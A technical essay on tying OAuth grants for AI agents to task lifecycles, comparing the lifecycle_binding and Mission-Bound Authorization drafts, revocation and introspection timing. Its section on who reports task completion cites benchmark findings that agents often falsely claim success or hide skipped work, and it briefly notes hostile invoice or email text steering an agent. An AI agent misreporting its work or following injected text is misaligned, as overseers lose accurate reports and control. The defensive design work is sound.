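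*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may repeatedly approve the same action out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and that software that learns from past approvals could wrongly treat this as growing trust. If the accounting service relaxed its login rule after ten successful logins, it could be doing so for a user who had stopped reading the prompts.

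The usual remedy is to prompt only for the few actions that need a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that first blocks anything a rule forbids, then allows low-risk actions automatically and sends the rest to a human. The rules depend on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone can undo it. For the invoice agent, the service might refuse payments above $5,000, allow those up to $1,000 to known suppliers and require a login for the rest. The service would still pay a forged $900 invoice from a known supplier without a prompt.

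*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes similar controls in existing products. Cursor lets administrators choose whether to allow an action, warn about it, require step-up authentication or deny it. The coding agent Codex can work inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and asks for approval only when an operation would reach outside it. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a user edit an action's details before approving it.

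Another coding agent, Devin, asks the user to approve a whole plan and later to review the finished code changes. The invoice agent could similarly list all its large payments and ask for one login and one decision. The user would answer fewer prompts and could compare the payments. But each later request would reach the accounting service separately, so the service would need a way to check it against the approved plan, for example a stored record such as a Mission.

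## Tying a grant to the state of a task

A stored plan or a task name in a token has no effect unless a service acts when the task ends. The authorization server is well placed to do this because it holds the grant and issues every token from it. Two proposals from 2026 assign it this role. With lifecycle_binding, the authorization server revokes the grant when a task tracker reports that the task is over. With Mission-Bound Authorization, it stores the approved task as a record called a Mission and issues tokens only while that record is active.

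*Policy, Lifecycle, and Intent Extensions for OAuth Rich Authorization Requests* (Chen and Su, 2026) defines lifecycle_binding, and *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) defines the Mission. Both are individual Internet-Drafts, not IETF standards. Chen and Su first posted their draft in February, and the April revision expires on 24 October unless they renew or replace it. McGuinness's draft dates from July and expires on 7 January 2027.

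### Revoking the grant when the task ends

The lifecycle_binding field goes inside an authorization_details object, next to the fields that describe the permission. For the invoice agent's permission to post entries it could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "ledger_entry",
  "actions": ["post"],
  "currency": "USD",
  "max_amount": "500.00",
  "lifecycle_binding": {
    "type": "task_status_webhook",
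    "task_id": "recon-2026-q3",
    "termination_states": ["COMPLETED", "FAILED", "CANCELLED"]
  }
}
```

A webhook is a message that one service sends to an address another service has set up in advance. It is the only kind of signal the draft defines. The sequence runs as follows:

1. The agent includes the field in its authorization request.
2. The user approves. The authorization server records that the task "recon-2026-q3" belongs to this grant and issues the tokens.
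3. At 09:20 the user accepts the work. The task tracker changes the task's state to COMPLETED and notifies the authorization server.
4. The authorization server looks up the grant for that task and immediately revokes it, along with every token issued from it.
5. The agent sends another request. The accounting service sees lifecycle_binding in the token, checks with the authorization server and refuses.

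Revocation doesn't change the signed token the agent holds, so step 5 needs a check. Chen and Su require a resource server to check such a token with a real-time method, such as introspection or a feed of revoked tokens, rather than rely on exp alone.

This duty only helps if the resource server knows about it. As with any new constraint, an older server may ignore the field and accept the token until the expiry time in `exp`.

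The list of termination states also needs checking, because the agent supplies it. In the draft's travel-booking example, the list contains COMPLETED and CANCELLED_BY_USER but no state for failure. If the booking job crashes and the tracker reports FAILED, nothing in the list matches and the grant stays valid. A spelling difference between the list and the tracker's messages would have the same effect. The authorization server should compare the list with the tracker's actual terminal states before it issues anything.

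Giving each task its own grant is also safest. The field belongs to a single object, so a request could tie one permission to the invoice task and another to a different task. But the draft requires the server to revoke the whole grant when a bound task ends, which would also end access for the task still running.

### When the notice never arrives

If the tracker's message is lost, the authorization server still lists the grant as active, so even a real-time introspection check returns "active" and the accounting service keeps accepting the token. Chen and Su acknowledge that the design depends entirely on reliable notices and call exp an essential fallback.

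The result depends on how the authorization server handles renewals. In the table, the agent receives a one-hour token at 09:00 and the task ends at 09:20. The accounting service introspects the token on every request, except in the last row.

| What happens | Access ends | Excess lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Notice arrives after 2 seconds | 09:20:02 | 2 s |
| First notice lost, tracker retries after a minute | 09:21 | 1 min |
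| Notice lost, agent has no refresh token | 10:00 | 40 min |
| Notice lost, agent renews, grant ends at 13:00 | 13:00 | 3 h 40 min |
| Notice lost, agent renews, grant has no deadline | when someone revokes it | no fixed limit |
| Notice arrives, but the service checks only exp | 10:00 | 40 min |

Each renewal sets a later exp, so the fallback works only if the authorization server also applies the user's 13:00 deadline to the grant. The lifecycle_binding object has no field for this deadline, so the server must get it from elsewhere.

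The draft requires "robust error handling and fallbacks" but doesn't specify them. The tracker could repeat its message until the authorization server acknowledges it. Alternatively, the authorization server could check the task's state with the tracker before every renewal. With that check and five-minute tokens, a lost message would extend the agent's access by at most about five minutes.

Checking the task's state before first issuing a grant would also close a smaller gap. If the user cancels the task in the tracker while the consent page is still open, the cancellation notice arrives before any grant exists. The authorization server has nothing to revoke and may then issue a grant for a task that has already ended.

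### From a proposed task to a stored Mission

The main example in McGuinness's draft is a reconciliation of third-quarter invoices, so the invoice agent fits it with few changes. The agent begins by describing the task instead of asking for scopes. This description is the Mission Intent:

```
{
  "goal": "Reconcile Q3 invoices, post corrections up to $500",
  "resources": ["https://ledger.example"],
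  "success_criteria": ["All Q3 invoices reconciled"],
  "expires_at": "2026-10-01T13:00:00Z",
  "controls": { "max_derivations": 48 }
}
```

The rest of the process has four steps:

1. The agent sends the Mission Intent directly to the authorization server, not through the user's browser.
2. The authorization server treats it as an untrusted proposal and works out which permissions the task needs. The result, called the Authority Set, is a list of authorization_details. Here it would allow the agent to read invoices from July to September and post entries of up to $500.
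3. The server authenticates the person who will approve the task and shows them the permissions, along with the goal and the deadline. The approver may be the user or someone else, such as a manager.
4. If that person agrees, the server computes two hashes, stores the Mission as active and issues an authorization code tied to it.

The approval page has to show the permissions as well as the goal because nothing in the design proves that the two match. A server could derive far more permissions from "reconcile Q3 invoices" than the task needs. In another part of Chen and Su's draft, the user instead approves a goal and some limits, such as a business trip for at most €2,000. The agent then exchanges its first token for more specific ones as the work proceeds, and the authorization server decides each time whether the request fits the goal. This approach suits tasks whose steps nobody knows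 in advance, but the user doesn't see the specific permissions when approving.

Different authorization servers may derive different permissions from the same Mission Intent, because the draft leaves derivation to local policy. The agent can reduce this uncertainty by proposing specific permissions, which the server then only narrows. In that case, the same proposal under the same policy version must always give the same result. A server that uses a language model to interpret free text can't guarantee this, so an auditor would find it harder to check its decision later.

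The draft also defines a few shared constraints, including max_amount, which limits the amount of each action and specifies a currency. A limit of 500 therefore applies to each entry rather than to the whole task. But the base draft has no cumulative limits, so it can't express the user's maximum of 40 entries and $20,000.

### What the two hashes are for

A hash is a digest of some data, so any change to the data gives a different value. The authorization server computes one over the task and one over the permissions:

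```
intent_hash    = SHA-256(canonical({
                   typ: "mission-intent",
                   iss: authorization server,
                   value: approved Mission Intent }))

authority_hash = SHA-256(canonical({
                   typ: "mission-authority-set",
                   iss: authorization server,
                   value: approved permissions }))
```

"Canonical" means the server first writes the data in one fixed form, so the same content always gives the same bytes. The typ field prevents anyone from passing off one hash as the other. Including the server's address prevents anyone from moving an approval record to a different server.

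Both hashes are in the stored Mission, and authority_hash is also in every access token. If the accounting company and the user later disagree about whether the approved limit was $500 or $5,000, an auditor can recompute authority_hash from the stored permissions and compare it with the value in an old token. The values will differ if someone has edited the permissions since that token was issued.

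Resource servers can't normally use the hash to decide on a request, because it covers the complete list of permissions and a token for one service usually contains only part of that list. Two tasks with identical permissions also have the same authority_hash, so a service has to use the Mission's identifier to tell which task a token belongs to.

### Issuing tokens only while the Mission is active

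A token issued to the invoice agent at 09:15 could contain these claims, among others (with the hash shortened):

```
{
  "aud": "https://ledger.example",
  "iat": 1790846100,
  "exp": 1790846400,
  "mission": {
    "id": "msn_4kT9wQ2xLr7VbN1sYc8ZpE",
    "issuer": "https://auth.example",
    "authority_hash": "sha-256:l3Kv..."
  }
}
```

The access token lasts 300 seconds, like the example token in McGuinness's draft, so the agent has to request a new one every five minutes to continue working. The authorization server must refuse to issue a token unless the Mission is active, whether the request is for a first token, a refresh, or an exchange for a narrower or delegated token. The server has to check the Mission's state and issue the token as one indivisible operation, so if it records a cancellation first, a refresh that arrives at almost the same moment fails.

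The base draft has only three states:

| State | How a Mission enters it | Can the server issue tokens? |
|---|---|---|
| active | someone approves the task | yes |
| revoked | the user, the approver or a policy ends it | no, permanently |
| expired | expires_at passes | no, permanently |

Suppose the user cancels at 09:17, and the accounting service checks only the token itself:

| Time | Event | Result |
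|---|---|---|
| 09:15:00 | agent refreshes | receives a token valid until 09:20:00 |
| 09:17:00 | user cancels | Mission becomes revoked |
| 09:17:30 | agent asks for a token for a helper | refused |
| 09:17:30 | agent posts an entry | accepted |
| 09:20:00 | agent refreshes | refused |
| 09:20:01 | agent posts an entry | refused, token expired |

Tokens issued before the cancellation remain valid until they expire, so the excess lifetime here is three minutes. With 300-second tokens it can reach five minutes, plus any clock difference. A resource server can end access sooner by introspecting the token, if the authorization server offers this. The response is "active" only if both the token and the Mission are active, and for an authorized caller it includes whether the Mission was revoked or expired.

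The Mission's own authorization server also may not issue a token with an exp later than the Mission's expires_at. If the agent refreshes at 12:58, its new token expires at 13:00 instead of 13:03. The same limit applies to the refresh token. This is stricter than the rule for the transaction tokens described earlier, which can outlast the access token that led to them.

The optional max_derivations field limits how many times the authorization server issues tokens for the Mission. Each successful code exchange, refresh or token exchange counts once, even if it produces both an access token and a refresh token. With a limit of 48, the agent could hold one five-minute token after another from 09:00 to 13:00, but every token it obtained for a helper would also count toward the limit. The draft's example allows 200 issuances, which at five minutes each would cover 16 hours and 40 minutes of a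 Mission that runs for eleven weeks.

This field doesn't limit what the agent does with each token. At two calls per second, 48 five-minute tokens would allow 28,800 calls, so the budget of 40 entries still needs its own counter.

### Finishing and pausing a Mission

The three core states don't include "completed". The Mission Intent can list success criteria, such as "All Q3 invoices reconciled", but only for the approver and auditors to read. The draft forbids the authorization server from using them to grant or withhold authority. The company's software must therefore revoke the Mission when the user accepts the work at 09:20. The record will then read "revoked", as it would after a cancellation, so an auditor needs another record to tell completion from cancellation.

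McGuinness requires every deployment to let the user, the approver or an administrator revoke a Mission by its identifier, even if they hold none of its tokens. This is an improvement on OAuth's standard revocation request, which names one token at a time. But the draft doesn't define the request for revoking a Mission, so a task tracker that works with five authorization servers may need five different integrations.

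A companion document, *Mission Status and Lifecycle for OAuth 2.0*, covers the missing operations. According to the base draft, it adds a suspended state and a standard interface for suspending, resuming and completing a Mission. Waiting for a human approval in the middle of a task remains future work. Other companions extend the design further:

| Companion | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Mission Lifecycle Signals | notices of state changes for other services |
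| Mission-Bound Runtime Enforcement | a check of each important action against the Mission's current state |
| Mission Consumption Metering | cumulative limits, such as a budget or a number of calls |
| Mission Expansion | a successor Mission with more authority, after a new approval |
| Mission Cross-Domain Projection | acceptance of the Mission by an authorization server elsewhere |
| Mission Consent Evidence | a hash of the information prepared for the approver |

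The July draft cites all of these from its author's project site, without Internet-Draft version numbers, so they are at an earlier stage than the base draft.

Older software can handle new states because only the exact word "active" permits access. A resource server that doesn't recognize "suspended" must treat it as inactive.

Even with the companion, a pause takes effect gradually. If the user suspends the invoice task at 09:08, a token issued at 09:05 still works until 09:10 at any service that doesn't introspect it. After the user resumes the task at 09:15, the agent can refresh again without a new consent. With lifecycle_binding, a designer could add "PAUSED" to the termination states, but a pause would then permanently revoke the grant, and the agent would need a new one to continue.

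### Helpers and additional permissions

A helper gets its token from the authorization server through an exchange, so the server can refuse to issue one once the Mission has ended. This avoids the weakness of offline narrowing but requires contacting the server for each new delegation.

By default, an agent can't delegate a permission in a Mission. The Authority Set has to specify which permissions may pass to helpers, to what depth and to which kinds of helper. In McGuinness's example, a helper may read invoices but can't receive the permission to write to the ledger. The depth limit restricts the length of a chain of helpers, not the number of helpers the main agent can have. To control that number, a deployment has to name the permitted helpers or use max_derivations.

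A Mission's authority can only narrow after approval. If the invoice agent discovers at 09:12 that it needs to pay a supplier, it needs approval for a new or successor Mission. Hostile text in an invoice therefore can't cause the authorization server to add payments to the existing Mission, though it can still lead the agent to misuse the permissions the Mission already contains.

McGuinness recommends a separate Mission for each task. An assistant that plans a picnic and also manages a user's travel would have two Missions, so cancelling the picnic would end only the picnic's permissions. But every service that receives a token from the same Mission sees the same identifier, so services can link the user's activity by comparing their logs. McGuinness accepts this in exchange for easier auditing.

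### The two designs compared

| | lifecycle_binding | Mission-Bound Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| What ends the access | the tracker reports a listed state | someone revokes the Mission, or its deadline passes |
| Extra traffic | one notice per task, plus introspection or a revocation feed | one renewal per token lifetime |
| Excess lifetime when everything works | the delay of the notice and of the check | up to one token lifetime |
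| Nobody reports the end | the token lasts until exp, and renewals can continue | renewals continue until expires_at or max_derivations |
| Authorization server goes offline | services that introspect can't confirm the token and should refuse | the current token works until exp, then the agent stops |
| Changes to resource servers | a real-time check for every token with the field | enforcement of authorization_details, with the state check optional |

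Suppose the invoice agent makes 240 requests during its 20 minutes. With lifecycle_binding and introspection on every request, the accounting service sends 240 queries to the authorization server, and access ends within seconds of the notice. With a Mission and five-minute tokens, the agent sends three refresh requests after its first token and the accounting service sends no queries, but access can continue for up to five minutes. These figures follow from the rules in the drafts, not from measurements of running systems.

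The Mission design is easier to introduce where other companies run the resource servers. A resource server that supports only scopes can still accept the tokens, and the authorization server still refuses renewals after the task ends. But that resource server won't enforce the $500 limit. A resource server that supports authorization_details for Missions must reject any request whose constraints it can't enforce.

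An authorization server may also issue ordinary tokens, which aren't linked to the state of a task. An agent that held one for the same ledger could keep using the ledger after its Mission ended. A resource server can prevent this by rejecting tokens without the mission claim.

Five minutes may be too long for some actions. McGuinness considers the base design sufficient for low-risk work and recommends an additional check for important actions that an agent takes on its own. The draft classes a ledger entry as one of these. With the runtime companion, the accounting service would obtain permission based on the Mission's current state before each posting. This would remove most of the excess lifetime for postings, but at least those requests would again create the extra traffic that the base design avoids.

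A company could also combine the two drafts. The tracker would send its notice when the user accepts the work, and the authorization server would then revoke the Mission. No resource server would have to introspect the token, and access would end within five minutes. If the notice got lost, expires_at would still stop all renewals at 13:00.

### Whether OAuth needs a new kind of record

McGuinness argues that OAuth has no existing object that represents an approved task. Authorization details describe what the agent may do but not which task the permission is for, and they have no lifecycle of their own. An access token's identifier refers only to that token. A refresh token lets the agent continue, and a consent record shows that someone once approved, but neither records whether the work is still authorized.

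A sceptic could object that the grant is already a stored record, to which an authorization server can add a task identifier, a state and a deadline. Chen and Su propose something close to this. McGuinness replies that proposals linking authorization details to a task through webhooks lack a durable approved record, a check of the task's state when a token is issued, and the two hashes.

The difference in issuance is smaller than it appears, because revoking a grant also stops an agent from refreshing its tokens. The stronger arguments for a Mission are the single deadline that no token may outlast, the identifier that anyone authorized can use to end the task, and the evidence of what the approver accepted. A company that controls its own authorization server could add the deadline and the identifier to its existing grants. It would need a shared specification mainly when other companies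 have to understand the same record. *Mission-Bound OAuth*, a four-part series about the design, itself ends with a critique of whether the Mission model belongs in OAuth.

For many jobs, neither proposal is worth the extra work. McGuinness advises leaving OAuth unchanged for single requests, for services that act in their own name and for short authorizations whose lifetime already matches the task. Suppose an agent needs two minutes to download one bank statement and receives a three-minute token with no refresh token. Access ends at most one minute after the download. A Mission with the same token would not end access any sooner, because revoking the Mission doesn't affect a token already issued. The user would also have to approve a more complicated request. With lifecycle_binding, the bank could end access a minute sooner, but only if it were connected to the task tracker through its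 authorization server and checked every request.

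## Who reports that a task has finished

The authorization server can end a grant when its task ends only if it receives a report that the task is over. With lifecycle_binding, the task tracker sends this report, and with a Mission, somebody has to request revocation. Neither design can correct a false report. If the tracker marks the invoice task as complete at 09:12 while 17 corrections remain, the authorization server still ends the grant.

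### Five possible reporters

| Reporter | What it can observe | Possible gain from a wrong report | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agent | its own steps and the replies it receives | an early report makes the work look successful, a late one keeps the access | mistakes a failed call or an unfinished plan for a result |
| the program that runs the agent | tool calls, errors, whether the process is running | a vendor paid per finished job gains from early reports, one paid by the hour from late ones | repeats the agent's claim, or crashes with the agent |
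| the accounting service | the requests it receives and the entries it posts | a service that charges per call gains from late reports | knows only its own part of the job |
| an independent check | the invoices, bank statement and ledger, if it has access to them | little, unless the agent's vendor runs it | accepts a wrong result |
| the user | whether the result is good enough and the job still wanted | can put off paying by putting off acceptance | is away, forgets, or accepts without looking |

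The authorization server can safely let an agent end its own access. A false report leaves work unfinished but gives the agent no new authority. However, a hijacked agent can withhold the report, so the server also needs a reporter that the agent doesn't control.

The program that runs the agent may not report independently of the agent. Wang, Wang and Wu found in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) that many agent frameworks let the model's own signals help decide whether to continue or stop. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), Advani studied agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Two of the four agent designs recorded "success" whenever they finished, whatever the result.

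*Bounded Loops* (2026) proposes leaving the decision to a check that the agent can't alter. For the invoice task, a program could confirm that every invoice from the quarter matches a payment and a ledger entry, or is on a list of exceptions for the user. Someone still has to measure how often the check accepts unfinished work.

A second language model is a weak substitute for such a check. Advani had five models judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. The newest of these models dates from 2025, so current models may do better. A simple classifier based on word patterns found 72% of the falsely reported successes by flagging 10% of the runs, but half of the flagged runs were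 false alarms, so it is useful for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for ending grants automatically.

Only the user can say whether they still want the job done. But a user who accepts the work after reading only the agent's summary is repeating the agent's report that the task has finished.

### How often agents wrongly report completion

Several benchmarks compare agents' claims with the state of the test environment. Some measure how many completion claims are false, which indicates how often such a report would end a grant too early. These include *BABA-Bench* (2026), in which agents pursue long cases for patients, and *CURA* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer. Advani and *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots by writing code, instead measure how many failed runs end with a claim of success.

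| Test | Measured among | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| *BABA-Bench* | 717 completion claims | 32% |
| *CURA* | 331 completion claims | 19% |
| Advani, airline and retail service | 1,288 failed runs | 45–48% |
| Advani, telecom service | 442 failed runs | 3% |
| Advani, AppWorld | 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status | 76% |
| *CodeActionBench* | failed attempts, out of 75 per configuration | 15–34% |

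False successes made up 36% of the failed customer-service runs in Advani's data but only 6% of all 9,876 runs, because most runs succeeded. The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer could check the result, but Advani cautions that a single domain can't establish this. The AppWorld runs used older models, such as GPT-4o.

Newer models also make false claims about completing tasks. In *BABA-Bench*, Claude Opus 5 had the most accurate completion claims, but 12% of them were wrong. In *CodeActionBench*, GPT-6 Astra wrongly claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts and Claude Opus 5 in 34.2%, though these figures come from small samples.

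Agents can also report a job as complete after skipping part of it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of test runs. In 59–96% of the incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent gave a misleading report, either claiming a complete review or not disclosing the gap. An invoice agent could skip five invoices and report that it had reconciled the quarter.

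An agent can falsely report that it has finished at any stage of a task. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) examined 124 runs of command-line work that agents ended themselves. In 14 of them, the agent had earned at least 75% of the score but stopped before meeting the final requirements. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested ten models in simulated physical environments and found that 65–88% of false success reports came before the agent had made any measurable progress.

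Some agents finish a task but don't report it. In *CURA*, agents solved 23 tasks without claiming completion, about 8% of the tasks they solved. Wang and colleagues asked customer-service agents to end each message with a tag naming the task's current stage, then compared the tags with the environment. GPT-6 Astra's tags were always correct during a task but only 48% were correct after completion, when the wrong tags named an earlier stage. It also wrapped its replies in a format that the strict parser rejected, so a tracker with that parser would have received no valid reports from it.

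Taking away an agent's access may cause it to report falsely that a task is finished. In a scripted test of nine models, Wang and colleagues withdrew a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False completion reports rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was no closer to completion. The test made both changes together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of losing the tool. Still, a tracker should be cautious about a completion report that arrives just after a service has refused the agent.

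### Task states in two protocols

Two common protocols define task states that a tracker could use. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server can return a task identifier for a long-running tool call so the client can ask for the result later. This feature moved from the experimental core into an official extension in July 2026, according to *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026). Agent2Agent (A2A), whose version 1.0 dates from March, lets one agent delegate work to another. The states below come from MCP's *Tasks* extension and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*.

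| Situation | MCP | A2A | Terminal? | What should happen to the task's access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| received or under way | working | submitted, working | no | continue |
| waiting for an answer | input_required | input-required | no | in doubt |
| waiting for authentication | – | auth-required | no | in doubt |
| finished | completed | completed | yes | end |
| ended with an error | failed | failed | yes | end |
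| stopped on request | cancelled | canceled | yes | end |
| agent declined the work | – | rejected | yes | end |
| unknown | – | unspecified | no | refuse until the state is known |

A task that is waiting for input may resume in a minute or never. The authorization server could stop renewing tokens until the input arrives, unless the agent has other work to do. Neither protocol has a state for a task that the user has paused, so the tracker or authorization server has to record a pause itself.

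An MCP task covers a single tool call, but the invoice job may need hundreds. If the authorization server tied the whole grant to one MCP task, the agent could lose its access after exporting the ledger. The export may also have failed even if the task's status is "completed", because the extension reserves "failed" for protocol errors. A call whose result contains a tool error still counts as completed.

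A list of termination states written for MCP also has to allow for A2A's spelling, "canceled".

An MCP server may delete a task after a period that the server sets and can later change. A tracker that checks the task's status too late may therefore find only that the task doesn't exist. The server can also make this period unlimited, so the period can't replace the grant's own deadline.

### Four errors in the invoice task

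Suppose the authorization server issues five-minute tokens from 09:00, renews each one as it expires, and ends the grant by 13:00. In every row except the first, the user accepts the finished work at 09:20.

| Error | What happens | Access ends | Effect of the 13:00 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| too early | agent reports completion at 09:12 with 17 corrections left | 09:15 | none, the agent has already lost access |
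| too late | acceptance reaches the tracker at 10:32 | 10:35, 75 min late | caps the delay at 3 h 40 min |
| never | tracker crashes at 09:14 | 13:00, 3 h 40 min late | ends the access |
| reopened | user reopens the same task at 11:00 | depends on the tracker | limits old tokens, but not a series of reopenings with new deadlines |

The authorization server can make an early report less damaging by suspending the grant instead of revoking it. If the independent check then finds 17 unmatched invoices, the agent can resume under the same grant. If the check passes and the user accepts, the server revokes the grant.

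According to the A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, an A2A task in a terminal state can't restart, and a follow-up becomes a new task with the same context identifier, which groups related work. This avoids the problems of reopening a task, and the authorization server can then record a new grant for the new task.

If the tracker instead changes the old task back to active at 11:00, a service that checks the task's state would again accept any surviving copy of a 4-hour token issued at 09:00, until the token expires at 13:00.

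If the tracker reuses the identifier, a delayed copy of the 09:20 completion notice that arrives at 11:01 could also end the reopened task. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, advises software that receives these notices to expect duplicates. The agent may also repeat its report after the task is done, as most models did in scripted tests by Wang and colleagues. A new identifier for each task lets the server ignore such reports.

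### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a regular message confirming that the task is still active. If the messages stop, the authorization server stops renewing tokens. Zhu and Wang note that renewing credentials this way limits how long authority lasts after its controller is lost.

Suppose the tracker sends a heartbeat every minute and the authorization server tolerates three minutes of silence. The last heartbeat arrives at 09:14, and then the tracker crashes. The agent renews its token at 09:15, but the server refuses the next renewal at 09:20. Access ends then instead of at 13:00. In general:

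```
longest access after the last heartbeat = silence limit + token lifetime

= 3 min + 5 min

= 8 min
```

This also limits how long a token can stay valid after the task ends, because the task was still active at the last heartbeat. With a 4-hour token, the same heartbeat would allow up to 4 hours and 3 minutes, unless the accounting service also checked the grant.

If the server ended the grant as soon as messages stopped, a network fault of a few minutes would also interrupt a healthy task. The server should therefore suspend the grant at first. It can end the grant permanently if the messages don't resume.

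A heartbeat from the agent itself shows only that the agent is running. In *CURA*, four of the six failed runs that reached the step limit were stuck in loops, and three of these kept reopening the same spreadsheet tool. An agent in such a loop could send heartbeats until the deadline. A tracker that never received the user's acceptance would also keep confirming that the task was active, so the grant still needs its time limit.

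### Tasks without an end

Some tasks have no event that marks them as finished. If a user asks an agent to monitor an inbox for supplier invoices and post them to the ledger, an afternoon without invoices doesn't mean the task is over. Ending access after a period of inactivity doesn't work either, because the agent keeps checking the inbox even after the user has lost interest.

Alternatively, the user can re-approve access periodically. With a 30-day grant, access continues for at most 30 days after the user stops needing the agent, and for 15 days on average if the need is equally likely to end at any time. A 7-day grant reduces the average to 3.5 days, but the user gets 52 approval requests a year instead of 12 and is more likely to approve them out of habit. Each request could list what the agent did since the last approval, so the user has something to judge.

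The company can also divide the assignment into tasks that do end. The agent keeps standing permission to read the inbox, while each new invoice starts a separate task with permission to post one entry. In A2A, these tasks could share a context. If 12 invoices arrive in a day and each task takes two minutes, the agent has permission to post for 24 minutes a day instead of 24 hours.

This division only helps if the agent can't open tasks freely. Otherwise, hostile text in an email could lead it to open one and obtain permission to post. A separate program could open a task only when the supplier is known and the invoice number is new. It could also limit the entry to $500. The standing permission to read the inbox would still need periodic re-approval.

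## How quickly an ended grant stops working

When the user accepts the invoice work at 09:20, the task tracker has to register the acceptance, the authorization server has to receive a notice, and every service that accepts the agent's token has to find out. The delay at one service is:

```
delay = detection + notice
        + min(remaining life, distribution + cached decision)
```

Suppose the agent uses 5-minute tokens and renews each one as it expires:

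| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| detection | the tracker registers the user's acceptance | 20 s |
| notice | the tracker's message reaches the authorization server | 2 s |
| distribution | the change reaches the accounting service | close to 0 s if the service queries the server itself |
| cached decision | the service reuses an earlier answer | up to 10 s |
| remaining life | what is left of the newest token when the authorization server gets the notice | 4 min 38 s |

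The agent renews its token at 09:20:00, and the authorization server gets the notice at 09:20:22. If the accounting service checks only exp, access ends at 09:25:00. If it uses introspection and keeps each answer for 10 seconds, access ends by 09:20:32.

An agent with a refresh token can keep renewing its access token until the authorization server is notified that the grant should end, so the access token's remaining life doesn't limit the time taken by detection and notice. If the agent has no refresh token, the access token's `exp` time limits the total delay, including detection and notice. Any allowance for clock differences adds to the token's remaining life.

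The slowest service determines the excess lifetime. If nine companies refuse the token by 09:20:32 and the tenth checks only exp, the excess is still five minutes. Faster distribution also can't make up for a late report. When the acceptance didn't reach the tracker until 10:32, five-minute tokens ended access at 10:35, 75 minutes late. Introspection would have ended it only three minutes sooner.

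### Short tokens and revocation requests

Short-lived tokens limit the delay after the notice to one token lifetime, as in the Mission design. They also limit how long agents can work while the authorization server is offline. With five-minute tokens, a ten-minute outage interrupts every running task.

Shorter lifetimes can also cause problems even without an outage. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* says the company tried them and found that they made its services less reliable and worse to use "without eliminating risks". Microsoft does not publish the lifetimes it tried or any measurements.

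A program that has finished with a token can also ask the authorization server to end it. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, defined the request, which is now a proposed standard known as RFC 7009:

```
POST /revoke HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded
Authorization: Basic CLIENT_CREDENTIALS

token=REFRESH_TOKEN&token_type_hint=refresh_token
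```

1. The agent's software sends the token and proves its own identity.
2. The authorization server checks that it issued the token to this client.
3. It invalidates the token and returns status 200. It returns 200 for an unknown token too, because the client has nothing left to do.
4. If the server returns 503, the software must assume that the token still exists and can try again later.

To end a grant, the software should send the refresh token to the server for revocation. A server that can revoke access tokens should then also invalidate every access token from the same grant. If the software sends only the access token, the server may leave the refresh token valid, and the agent could use it to get another access token.

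This request shortens only the notice. The accounting service doesn't receive it, so a signed access token keeps working there until its exp time unless the service learns of the ending another way. Lodderstedt and colleagues observed in 2013 that no standard covered this exchange between the two servers. One request per task adds little load, but only the client holding the token can send it, so the tracker still needs its own way to end the grant, such as a lifecycle_binding notice.

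### Introspection

Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, standardised the query that a resource server can make about a token. This is RFC 7662:

1. The accounting service sends the agent's token to the authorization server and proves its own identity. Without that proof, an attacker could test guessed tokens until one worked.
2. The authorization server checks everything that applies to the token, including its expiry, its signature, any revocation and whether this service may accept it.
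3. It returns `"active": true`, usually with the scope and expiry, or only `"active": false`.

The server should not explain a negative answer, since the reason could reveal its internal state. The accounting service therefore can't tell a paused task from a finished one. It refuses the request in both cases, and the agent's software has to get the reason from the authorization server or the tracker.

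If the accounting service queries the authorization server for every request, the delay after the notice is about the time one query takes. But as soon as the server can't answer, the service has to refuse every request. Caching the answers reduces the load on the server and the service's dependence on it. The service may reuse an answer for a while, though never past the token's exp, and it won't detect a revocation in the meantime. Richer leaves the cache time to each deployment and suggests weighing the sensitivity of the data against the likelihood of a revocation while the answer is cached. Revocation is rare for an ordinary login, but a task's grant nearly always ends before its time limit, which is a reason to use a shorter cache time for agents.

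### The load from 1,000 tasks

Suppose 1,000 tasks run at once and each makes two calls a second to one service. Each task has one token and no helpers, and its calls arrive at random times. Tokens are renewed exactly at expiry, and the renewals are spread evenly. With 5-minute tokens, the authorization server issues 1,000 / 300, or about 3.3, tokens a second. If the service introspects the token on every call, the authorization server answers 2,000 queries a second.

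A cache reduces the queries by the same formula that Gray and Cheriton derived for leases. With R calls a second per task and a cache time of t seconds:

```
queries per second = 1000 × R / (1 + R × t)
```

| Cache time | Queries per second | Longest delay after the notice | Calls by one agent in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2,000 | one query | at most the call in progress |
| 1 s | 667 | 1 s | about 2 |
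| 10 s | 95 | 10 s | about 20 |
| 60 s | 17 | 60 s | about 120 |
| 300 s | 3.3 | 300 s | about 600 |

Caching for ten seconds removes 95% of the queries. Extending the cache to a minute removes only another 79 queries a second and adds 50 seconds to the longest delay. A five-minute cache gives the same load and longest delay as five-minute tokens, so a company that can tolerate a five-minute delay doesn't need introspection.

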